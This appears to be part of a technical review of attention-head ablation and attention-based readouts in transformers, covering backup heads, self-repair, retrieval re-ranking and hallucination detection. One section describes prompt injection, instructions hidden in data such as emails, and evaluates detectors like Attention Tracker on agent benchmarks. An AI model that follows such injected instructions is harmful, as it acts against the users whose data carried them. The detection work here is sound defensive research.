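Transformer software usually joins the outputs of a layer's heads into one vector and multiplies it by an output matrix. To remove a head, the software must zero that head's part of the vector before the multiplication. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program that instead zeroed a slice of the product, where each number can include contributions from every head.

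Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce one number, 3 from head A and 2 from head B. The output matrix multiplies A's number by (1, 1) and B's by (2, −1), so the layer adds

$$3\,(1, 1) + 2\,(2, -1) = (3, 3) + (4, -2) = (7, 1)$$

to the residual stream. Suppose also that the logit of the right answer is simply the second entry.

| | Layer's output | Answer's logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
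| Both heads intact | (7, 1) | 1 | – |
| A removed correctly | (4, −2) | −2 | −3 |
| First output entry zeroed, to "remove" A | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| B removed correctly | (3, 3) | 3 | +2 |
| Second output entry zeroed, to "remove" B | (7, 0) | 0 | −1 |

Head A supports the answer and head B works against it. The faulty method makes A look irrelevant and B look helpful.

Huang compared the two methods on GPT-2 Small. In the task, the model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, then has to supply the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects the two methods measured had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same was true in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, where the correlation was 0.001.

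The faulty method still produces a ranking, so the mistake doesn't show in the results. Huang's code includes tests to check that it zeroes only the chosen head's slice. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also zeroes heads in the right place, before the output matrix.

### Floors, ceilings and controls

GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of a set of simple sums. An ablation can't lower accuracy on the sums any further, which is called a floor effect. Near the top of the scale, an ablation can hurt the model without lowering accuracy, which is called a ceiling effect. For example, if the probability of the right word drops from 90% to 50%, that word may still be the model's first choice, so accuracy stays the same. The natural logarithm of the probability does change, from −0.11 to −0.69, so Huang used it as the score.

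Huang chose the top five heads using 100 copying examples and measured their effect on 100 others. Using the same examples for both steps would have exaggerated the heads' importance, because some heads are chosen partly by luck. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which is equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third.

For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029. Huang also drew 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five, because four of the chosen heads are in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network. The average effect of these sets was 0.051. No set in either group matched the effect of the chosen heads, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws.

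The chosen heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter for other tasks too. In GPT-2 Small, Huang subtracted the effect of removing them on the sums from the effect on copying and got 0.139, which means that removing them also reduced performance on the sums by about 0.27. Roughly 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2 it was 0.492, and no random set matched it (p = 0.001). There is therefore good evidence that the chosen heads are specific to copying in DistilGPT2, but not in GPT-2 Small.

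Sums are a poor control task for GPT-2 Small because it can't do them, and a change in the probability of an answer the model never gives is hard to interpret. Gema and colleagues had a better control for their retrieval heads, since their models could do the other tasks.

Another reason for caution is that three of the five heads are in the first layer. They can't be induction heads, which depend on the output of a head in an earlier layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) places the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Large between layers 16 and 22 of 36. The first-layer heads may supply information that copying needs, or they may do some general processing of words. An ablation can show that a model needs a head for a task without showing which part of the task the head does.

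### Backup heads

The best-known case of a model making up for missing heads comes from the task that Dahiya and Blondin also used. Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small does this. The model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, and that name's logit is 3.56 higher than the other's on average. Three heads, which they called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

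When the researchers removed all three heads, the gap between the logits fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to supply the name. The researchers picked out the eight with the largest effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, while others copied both names or favoured the wrong one.

The name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, but this ablation alone makes them look almost unimportant. Ablating heads one at a time also does little to identify the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of removing each from the intact model. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen ordinary head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised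 this to 94%.

McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to two copy-suppressing heads, which subtract less from the name's logit once the name movers no longer raise it.

Both kinds of compensation also occur when retrieval heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The net contribution of backup heads grew, while the suppression shrank and had almost disappeared by the tenth removal. Once suppression reaches zero, it can't fall further to compensate, so later removals may do more damage than earlier ones. This could be one reason models in masking experiments sometimes lose little performance at first and then fail abruptly.

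### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters. They named the effect after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In their experiments, they removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about the sport a player is known for.

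They compared each layer's direct effect on the answer's logit with the change in that logit when they removed the layer. Removal usually lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though it can also break later steps. Changes in later layers made up for part of the loss. This compensation was strongest for middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. In the examples they examined closely, one later attention layer contributed more, and later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less.

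Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) attributes the effect to hierarchical structure in the training data, and argues that larger models will have more of this redundancy.

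### Self-repair of single heads

In Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, the question is how often this happens when only one head is missing and the text is ordinary. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, removing it changes the direct effect by −0.5. If the logit then falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. An ablation study would measure a drop of only 0.2, understating the head's direct contribution by more than half.

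They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families. Part of it involves no response from any other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything that remains counts for slightly more. With $S$ for the size before removal and $S'$ for the size after, this alone gives

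$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the logit was 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, almost exactly the drop in the previous example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Some of the rest comes from small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed.

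There is no simple way to correct for self-repair, because it varies widely from token to token even for one head. Sometimes it more than makes up for the removed head's contribution, and the model does better without the head. Rushing and Nanda also informally observe that self-repair doesn't seem to happen for induction heads. If that holds up, removing a single head is a more reliable test for induction heads than for the late heads that write an answer.

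A single ablation can't show whether a "backup" component switches on only when a head is removed or always responds in proportion to that head's output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that deleting a head is one point on a scale. The two kinds of component can look the same at that point, but removing half of the head's output could distinguish them.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, ran a test of this kind on whole layers. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even in an intact model. They varied the earlier layer's output between zero and double its normal size, and the next layer's opposition changed roughly in proportion. When they removed the output, the next layer wrote partly in the missing layer's direction.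 Some compensation may therefore be an ordinary response that removal exposes. But GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern doesn't explain the backup name movers.

### Removing heads in groups

Removing a head together with its backups avoids some of these problems, but the result then describes the group rather than any one head. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) assembled sets of heads whose joint removal produced a target impairment. By construction, no head in the larger sets could produce it alone. Yet for 4,484 of the 4,600 heads in all the sets, keeping that one head while removing the rest of its set prevented the impairment. This is partly due to the all-or-nothing threshold, but it shows why dividing a group's effect among its members makes little sense.

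The effects of removing heads separately can also add up to more than the effect of removing them together. *The Communication Map* removed five induction heads and then, separately, the rest of the group they belonged to. In four models, the two effects summed to well over the effect of removing the whole group. Heads that work in sequence would produce this result. If one head prepares information for another, removing either can break the process, so adding the two effects counts the same loss twice.

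It is also hard to know when a group is complete. Wang and colleagues' full circuit for the name task had 26 heads. The circuit and the full model responded similarly when the researchers removed random heads or whole categories of heads from both. But when they searched deliberately, they found removals that affected the two very differently. The largest discrepancy was 87% of the original logit gap.

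Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, removed up to all eight heads from one layer at a time in a small transformer that continues number sequences. Averaged over the targeted layers, the model's ability to cope with corrupted numbers barely changed, but the average could hide a large effect in one layer.

### Induction heads and function vectors

A head can also look important for one function because it performs another. The main example is Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads drive most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested that proposal against a rival explanation in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

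The competing candidate is the function vector head, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten worked examples, such as pairs of opposites, and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. A head scores highly if this replacement raises the probability of the right answer.

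The top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores were related. In most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high by function vector score.

In Yin and Steinhardt's first test, removing induction heads lowered accuracy on new tasks more than removing random heads did. They then repeated the test but spared any induction head that was also among the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

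This is good evidence that earlier ablations overstated how much induction heads contribute to learning from examples in larger models. It doesn't show what the heads with both properties do, because the second test left them in place. The comparison also favours function vector heads, since their score measures how much they affect answering from examples, while the induction score measures only attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

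Much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from measuring different things. Olsson and colleagues' measure compares prediction errors early and late in a text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as model size increased.

The score can also rise when a model gets worse. If the error is 4.0 early in a text and 3.5 later, the score is 0.5. If an ablation raises those errors to 5.0 and 4.2, the score rises to 0.8. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. They suggested that the damage made ordinary prediction worse, which left more tokens for in-context learning to predict correctly.

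Induction heads may still matter during training. Many function vector heads in the Pythia models had high induction scores early on and lost them later, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Removing heads from a trained model can't show whether they were needed during training.

### Zero, mean and query ablation

Ablation methods differ in how much of a head they remove. The toy head from the start of this report, which predicts "Ruiz" after "Ana Ruiz met Ana", illustrates the difference. The mean row assumes, as before, that the head's average output adds 0.5 to the logit.

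| Method | What the head still writes | Added to the logit of "Ruiz" | Probability of "Ruiz" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | its normal output | 3.27 | 78% |
| Zero ablation | nothing | 0 | 12% |
| Mean ablation | its average output over other texts | 0.5 | 18% |
| Query set to zero | the plain average of the values in this prompt | 0.75 | 22% |

Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, including any constant amount that later layers rely on. It can also sharply change the size of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Zeroing the head's output shrank the stream every time, while replacing it with the head's output on an unrelated text, which is called resample ablation, shrank the stream 91% of the time. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that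 token.

Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the texts used for the average, so the choice of texts determines what the ablation tests. Every test sentence in Wang and colleagues' study repeats a name, and averaging over those sentences would have kept that information. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template so that the average kept information about the grammar.

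Query ablation removes only the head's ability to select which tokens to attend to. Gema and colleagues take their average query from 50 trials, although they describe the software as setting queries to zero. A zero query gives every token the same weight, so a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 tokens gets 0.4% of the attention. The needle's content almost disappears from the head's output, which otherwise stays fairly ordinary. An average query can still favour some keys, such as those of default tokens that attract attention in most texts. Query ablation suits a claim about retrieval, but it can miss a function that doesn't depend on where the head attends.

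The choice of ablation method doesn't always change the result. Yin and Steinhardt's main result held under mean ablation, zero ablation and replacement with outputs from other heads. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the damage in that study could come from giving later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

### What a claim about a head needs

Suppose someone claims that 20 particular heads retrieve dates from contracts. A convincing case would include:

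- a test showing that the code changes only those heads' results, before the output matrix
- a score with room to move in both directions, such as the log-probability of the right date
- contracts that played no part in choosing the heads
- many comparison sets of 20 other heads from the same layers
- a second task that the model can do and that needs no retrieval
- a repeat of the test that spares any heads with another known function, such as induction
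- at least two kinds of ablation, on single heads and on groups, alongside the heads' direct effect on the logit, so that compensation shows up as a gap

Even then, these heads might only prepare information that other heads retrieve. Researchers could test whether these heads carry the date itself by replacing the values they read with those from a contract with a different date.

By these standards, Bayram's result for OLMo-2 is strong evidence that the model depends on its retrieval heads as a group. Zeroing them ended retrieval, while zeroing the same number of random heads left accuracy at 100%. That difference is too large to be explained by self-repair or a lucky choice of heads. But accuracy in the control was at its ceiling, so zeroing the random heads could have reduced the model's confidence without changing any answers. The weakest inference is that a head does nothing because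 removing it left accuracy unchanged, since a backup head or a ceiling effect could produce the same result.

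## Do readings from chosen heads hold up on other tasks?

A head can be useful to someone who doesn't know its function. If its attention reliably lands on the passage that answers a question, software can record where it lands without changing the model. Researchers have used such readings to rank search results, flag answers that depart from their source, and detect planted text that diverts a model from its instructions. Each method depends on the data used to choose or weight the heads and may fail on other data. A simpler method may do just as well.

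### Query-focused retrieval heads

The original retrieval score finds heads that copy. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, wanted heads that find relevant passages even when the answer copies nothing from them. They put a set of passages in the prompt, followed by a question, and measure the attention that the question's tokens give to each passage. For head $h$, question $q$ and passage $d$,

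$$\text{QRscore}_h(q, d) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

Suppose the question has four tokens, and at these tokens the head gives the relevant passage 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 of its attention. The score is the average, 0.35. If several passages are relevant, their scores are added together. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so the examples only need labels marking the relevant passages.

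A few examples are enough to choose the heads. Zhang and colleagues used either 70 questions about long chat histories or 128 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They kept the 16 highest-scoring heads in models of up to 8 billion parameters and 32 in a 70-billion-parameter model. When they repeated the selection with three separate sets of 128 questions, any two lists of the top 64 heads had at least 50 in common. The overlap with the original retrieval heads was much smaller, with only 8 of the top 32 heads the same in Llama-3.1-8B.

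Their retriever, QRRetriever, averages the chosen heads' scores for each passage and ranks the passages by the result. Some passages attract attention whatever the question is, so QRRetriever also runs the prompt with "N/A" as the question and subtracts those scores. DySCO, the steering method from Ye and colleagues, reads the same kind of heads.

The table compares ways of choosing 16 heads. The first task is to rank randomly ordered search results from BEIR, a collection of search tasks in different fields. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as relevant results move up the first ten places. The second is to find the relevant parts of chat histories in LongMemEval, scored by the percentage found.

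| Heads read | BEIR, Llama-3.1-8B | LongMemEval, Llama-3.1-8B | BEIR, Qwen2.5-7B | LongMemEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All heads in the model | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| Original retrieval heads | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| New score, needle tests | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| New score, Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| New score, chat histories | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

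Most of the improvement over the original retrieval heads comes from the new score, since it appears even when the heads are chosen with needle tests. In the last two rows, heads chosen on chat histories rank search results about as well as heads chosen on search queries. On chat histories, heads chosen on search queries score 1.7 to 3 points lower than those chosen on chat histories.

The heads also worked on longer and harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose them using chat questions that need one fact, then tested them on questions that need several, in texts of 90,000 to 120,000 tokens. One test was CLIPPER, which asks models to check claims about books. The researchers used no CLIPPER examples to choose the heads. Llama-3.1-8B's heads ranked 97.0% of the relevant chapters in the top five, compared with 90.0% for Stella, a dedicated retrieval model.

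Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on CLIPPER rose from 63.9% to 74.1% when it was given only the top five chapters instead of the whole book. The same change did not help Llama-3.2-3B, which could not reason from the evidence its heads found. Those heads found 94.6% of the relevant chapters, but the model's accuracy was 24.4%, against 25.2% with the whole book.

QRRetriever's advantage over simpler methods is smaller in ordinary search. On BEIR, keyword search scored 38.4. Reranking 200 of its results with QRRetriever raised the score to 49.7 with Llama-3.1-8B. A method that reads all heads reached 48.5, and a small model trained specifically for ranking reached 48.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, QRRetriever scored only 44.2, below the small ranking model.

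### Penalising attention to the wrong passages

The query-focused score rewards a head for attending to the right passage even if the head attends to a wrong one almost as much. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, correct this with a contrastive score. Write $s_h(d)$ for the query-focused score of passage $d$, and $d^+$ for the relevant passage. Then

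$$\text{CoRe}(h) = \frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/t}}{\sum_{d} e^{s_h(d)/t}}$$

where the sum covers all the passages and $t$ controls how strongly the score responds to small differences. Suppose one head gives the right passage 0.30 of its attention and a wrong one 0.28, while another head gives them 0.10 and 0.01. The query-focused score prefers the first head. With $t = 0.1$, the contrastive score prefers the second, by 0.71 to 0.55.

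Tran and colleagues chose eight heads per model using 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, each with one right passage and 49 similar but wrong ones. They then re-ranked the top 40 results of a search system on BEIR. One BEIR task, Quora, involves finding duplicates of a given question.

| Ranking | BEIR average, Llama-3.1-8B | BEIR average, Qwen3-4B | Quora, Llama-3.1-8B | Quora, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
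| Search system's own order | 49.1 | 49.1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| All heads | 50.2 | 49.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| Query-focused heads | 51.3 | 48.6 | 74.6 | 61.0 |
| Contrastive heads | 52.1 | 52.4 | 82.3 | 81.2 |

On Quora, where the wrong candidates closely resemble the right ones, reading the query-focused heads produced worse rankings than reading every head. The contrastive heads did much better, but their rankings were still worse than the original search results. The choice of heads only partly explains this, because Tran and colleagues used one general instruction for every task and report that tailored instructions improved the rankings substantially.

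The same eight heads transferred well to other tasks. On BRIGHT, whose searches require reasoning, Qwen3-4B scored 27.7 with these heads, 23.7 with all heads and 14.8 with keyword search alone. On long documents in six languages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.5 with these heads and 40.2 with all heads. Choosing the heads using biomedical, scientific, financial or fact-checking data changed the BEIR average by at most 0.3 points, and at least six of the eight heads stayed the same. This is consistent with Anand and colleagues' finding, from ablation, of a shared pool of heads.

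Later re-rankers build on these heads. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) starts from 16 query-focused heads chosen using questions about stories. *HeadRank* (2026) trains the selected heads further, and *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) conditions the reading on reasoning. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) chooses heads separately for each query, on the grounds that the most useful ones differ between queries.

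### Lookback Lens and its successors

When a model has the right text in its prompt but writes something the text doesn't support, its attention might give a warning. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, made an early attempt to detect these errors. For each head, as the model writes each token, they compute

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

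Here $\bar{A}_{\text{context}}$ is the average weight on a token of the supplied text, and $\bar{A}_{\text{new}}$ is the average weight on a token the model has already written. A simple classifier combines the ratios of all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B. It was trained on answers and summaries in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts.

The usual score for such detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A detector trained on question answering scored 0.85 on summaries, and one trained on summaries scored 0.82 on question answering. Classifiers that instead read a layer's residual stream scored about the same, 0.84 and 0.85.

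These tests assumed that someone had already marked which stretch of text to judge, but a running system would not have those marks. Chuang and colleagues also applied the detector to every block of eight tokens. In this setting, it scored 0.87 and 0.85 on the tasks it was trained on. When trained on one task and tested on the other, it scored only 0.66 in both directions, and the residual-stream classifiers scored no more than 0.59.

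The signal was also spread across many heads. Keeping only the ten heads with the largest weights lowered the score on summaries from 0.85 to 0.71, so this method gives little support for reading just a few heads.

Newer tests are less favourable. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tried a variant of Lookback Lens on the six sources of HaluBench, a hallucination benchmark, using Qwen3-8B to process the texts. The variant scored between 0.51 and 0.88 on the source it was trained on. On the other five sources it averaged between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on the training source, which is no better than guessing. Two newer attention-based detectors, RAUQ and INTRYGUE, did transfer.

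Moving to another model is harder still, because head numbers are arbitrary. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of same-numbered heads in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on one unsupported token and found a correlation of 0.04. Its detector, also called LEMON, uses the attention from all heads and the probability the model gave each token it wrote. The network that processes the attention is designed to give the same result however the heads in a layer are numbered.

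Each detector was trained on five models and tested on a sixth, so that each of the six models was the test model once. Lookback Lens averaged 0.52, or 0.57 after similar heads were matched up. Token probabilities alone, a much simpler signal, gave 0.60. LEMON averaged 0.69, and 0.66 without token probabilities, so attention contains a signal that carries over to new models, though a fairly weak one.

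### ReDeEP

A model that contradicts a correct passage may have failed to use the passage, or relied too much on what it memorised in training. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measure the two separately. For each head, the external context score takes the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention and checks how similar their final vectors are to that of the token being written. The parametric knowledge score measures how much each feed-forward layer changes the predicted probabilities of the next token. With $E_h$ and $P_l$ for these scores,

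$$\text{suspicion} = \alpha \sum_{l} P_l - \beta \sum_{h} E_h$$

where the sums cover chosen late layers and chosen copying heads, whose OV circuits tend to write the token they read. The detector raises an alarm when late layers change the prediction a lot and the answer doesn't resemble what the copying heads attended to.

On RAGTruth, a hand-labelled set of answers based on supplied documents, ReDeEP scored 0.75 for Llama-3-8B's answers, against 0.71 for the best other method. For Llama-2-7B's answers, it scored 0.75 against 0.73. The choice of heads may not matter much, because 1,006 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads had a higher external context score on faithful answers than on unfaithful ones. That score may mostly reflect how closely an answer resembles the whole context.

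*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) compared ReDeEP with ordinary classifiers on two other datasets, SQuAD and Dolly. In three comparisons, ReDeEP scored between 0.57 and 0.69, while logistic regression scored between 0.69 and 0.81. ReDeEP also needs a lot of memory on long texts because it has to store the full table of attention weights, as *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out.

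A successor, *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trains a second network to split a model's internal activity into separate features, and reads those instead of attention heads. A detector trained this way on RAGTruth outperformed the model's own judgement of its answers on two other datasets. Transfer depended on varied training data. Among RAGTruth's three tasks, a detector trained on summaries transferred best.

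### Attention Tracker

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that a model is supposed to treat as data, such as an email it has to summarise. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that some heads attend less to the user's real instruction during such an attack. Their detector averages these heads' attention from the last token of the prompt to the user's instruction, and flags a possible attack when the average is low.

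The heads were chosen using 30 sentences written by GPT-4, each with and without a crude injected instruction. A head qualified only if the injection reduced its attention to the original instruction by much more than that attention normally varied. In Llama-3-8B, three of 1,024 heads qualified (about 0.3%). On a public set of short prompts, these heads scored 0.99, compared with 0.82 for all heads and 0.87 for a stricter rule that kept about one head. Across five models and two benchmarks, the scores ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

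Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on AI agents, which read long, structured output from tools such as banking or messaging software. They also built an alternative that uses every head and gives more weight to those whose attention rises or falls most consistently under attack. The table shows average AUROC over the same five models.

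| Method and training data | Short prompts | AgentDojo (agents) | InjecAgent (agents) | LLMail-Inject (email) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, generated sentences | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Attention Tracker, same benchmark | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| All heads weighted, generated sentences | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| All heads weighted, same benchmark | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

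The original heads are nearly useless on AgentDojo, and choosing new ones by the same rule hardly helps. One reason is that the effect reverses in some heads. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of heads attended *more* to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo prompt contained an attack, and Attention Tracker's rule discards all such heads. The weighted version can use them, but it needs examples from AgentDojo to identify them. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo cases, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap between the averages, 0.94 and 0.62, is large.

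Attention readings still transferred better than a classifier that read the last layer's residual stream. When trained on one benchmark and tested on another, Attention Tracker averaged 0.75, the weighted version 0.79, and the classifier 0.58. The classifier had done about as well as the weighted version on most of the benchmarks it was trained on.

### Predicting without causing

The re-ranking heads transfer much better than the detectors. This may be because re-ranking compares passages within one prompt. If a change of format halves a head's attention to every passage, their ranking stays the same. A detector compares one prompt with another, so the same change can look like an attack or an unsupported answer.

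Neither use requires the heads to cause the model's answer. Tran and colleagues removed the last half of the layers from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and their rankings stayed almost as good. A model normally needs those layers to write its answer, but the useful heads are in the middle layers, and later layers don't affect their attention. A head can therefore point reliably to the right passage even if the model doesn't use that passage in its answer. Sun and colleagues concluded that most of the unfaithful answers they studied occurred because the model lost the right information after the heads had attended to it. Increasing the heads' attention would do little to prevent such answers.

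The weights in a detector are an even poorer guide to causes. Chuang and colleagues found that some heads in Lookback Lens have negative weights, meaning that more attention to the context predicts an error. They inferred that both kinds of head are critical for factual answers, but there is a simpler possibility. Let $g$ be how much the model relies on the passage and $n$ some irrelevant variation, such as the effect of formatting. Suppose two heads have the readings

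$$x_1 = g + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best predictor of $g$ is $x_1 - x_2$. The second head has nothing to do with the passage, but it gets a negative weight because subtracting it cancels the noise in the first. A detector that relies on this cancellation can fail on new data. If another format reverses the second reading to $x_2 = -n$, the same formula gives $g + 2n$, which is worse than using the first head alone.

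There is causal evidence for the role of some of these heads. When Zhang and colleagues removed the top 32 query-focused heads from Llama-3.1-8B, the model failed almost completely on needle tests, while removing 32 original retrieval heads did much less damage. Sun and colleagues found that adding noise to the attention of copying heads hurt the model's prediction of faithful answers more than disturbing other heads did. Both results suggest that the model needs these heads as a group. They don't show that a low reading on a particular answer caused the mistake in it, because a confusing question could cause both the low reading and the mistake.

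A reading that only correlates with the outcome may be good enough for ranking or detection, but the correlation can disappear without the readings showing it. Attention Tracker still produces a score for every AgentDojo prompt, and only a check against labelled examples showed that the scores were close to random guessing.

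## What else changes when heads are edited?

Editing a head, unlike recording its attention, can change answers that nobody meant to change. For instance, PASTA made GPT-J write valid JSON more often but with less correct content, and forcing every head of a vision-language model to attend to one comic panel made its output unusable. Edits can cause such damage in four ways.

### Four routes to unintended effects

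A head's attention weights sum to 1, so when one token gains attention, others lose it. Suppose a head processing a word problem gives 10% of its attention to an instruction about tone and 45% to a price. Multiplying the instruction's weight by 20 and rescaling all the weights to sum to 1 raises the instruction to 69% and cuts the price to 16%, so the head passes on about a third as much information about the price as before.

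A head may also have more than one function. Suppose a prompt contains the false statement "The capital of Poland is London", and one head copies "London" into the answer. Removing the head prevents this. But if the same head helps to recall "Warsaw" when the prompt contains no claim about the capital, removing it also makes the model answer some questions incorrectly. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, concludes that this mixing of functions prevents researchers from cleanly isolating each one.

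Later layers depend on what a head writes. For example, an induction head relies on an earlier head, and removing that earlier head changes where the induction head attends, even though its own matrices stay the same. A list of heads made using the intact model may therefore be wrong after the first edit.

Finally, heads that share keys or values change together. Suppose two heads in a group read the same cached value for "Ruiz". One adds 2 to the logit of "Ruiz", and the other, a copy-suppressing head, subtracts 1.5. Doubling the value to strengthen the first head also doubles the second head's effect, so the logit rises by only 0.5 instead of 2.

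### Memory heads and context heads

Much of the evidence on heads with several functions comes from prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) took questions that a model answered correctly from memory, such as what the capital of France is, and put a false statement before each one, such as "The capital of France is Rome." They then blocked the last token's attention to parts of the prompt. In cases where GPT-2 XL still answered "Paris" despite the false statement, blocking attention to "Rome" in the middle and late layers made "Paris" more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely. The model therefore seemed to get the stored answer from the country's name and the false one from the city's.

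They concluded that some late heads are memory heads, which recall the stored answer, and others are context heads, which copy the answer in the prompt. They suggested that a head does one or the other. To find these heads, they replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt with a placeholder instead of the false city, keeping all other heads' outputs fixed. They scored the head by how much this changed the gap between the two answers' probabilities. Their method, PH3, zeroes the heads that most increase the unwanted answer's probability relative to the other answer's.

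Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the share of memory-based answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using questions about capitals also affected answers about official languages and continents.

Some answers from the edited models matched neither source. On the questions about continents, GPT-J always gave one of the two expected answers before the edit, but after PH3 removed memory heads, 27% of its answers were something else. This was the highest share in 30 tests on three models, and the share was below 10% in 25 of them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how pruning affects the model's other abilities and that the heads may have other functions.

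### Heads whose effect reverses

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the false claim is more persuasive. They compared a single false sentence with a paragraph of coherent false evidence. The table shows the four heads in a small Gemma model whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer in the single-sentence test. Each number is the change in an answer's probability when they removed that head.

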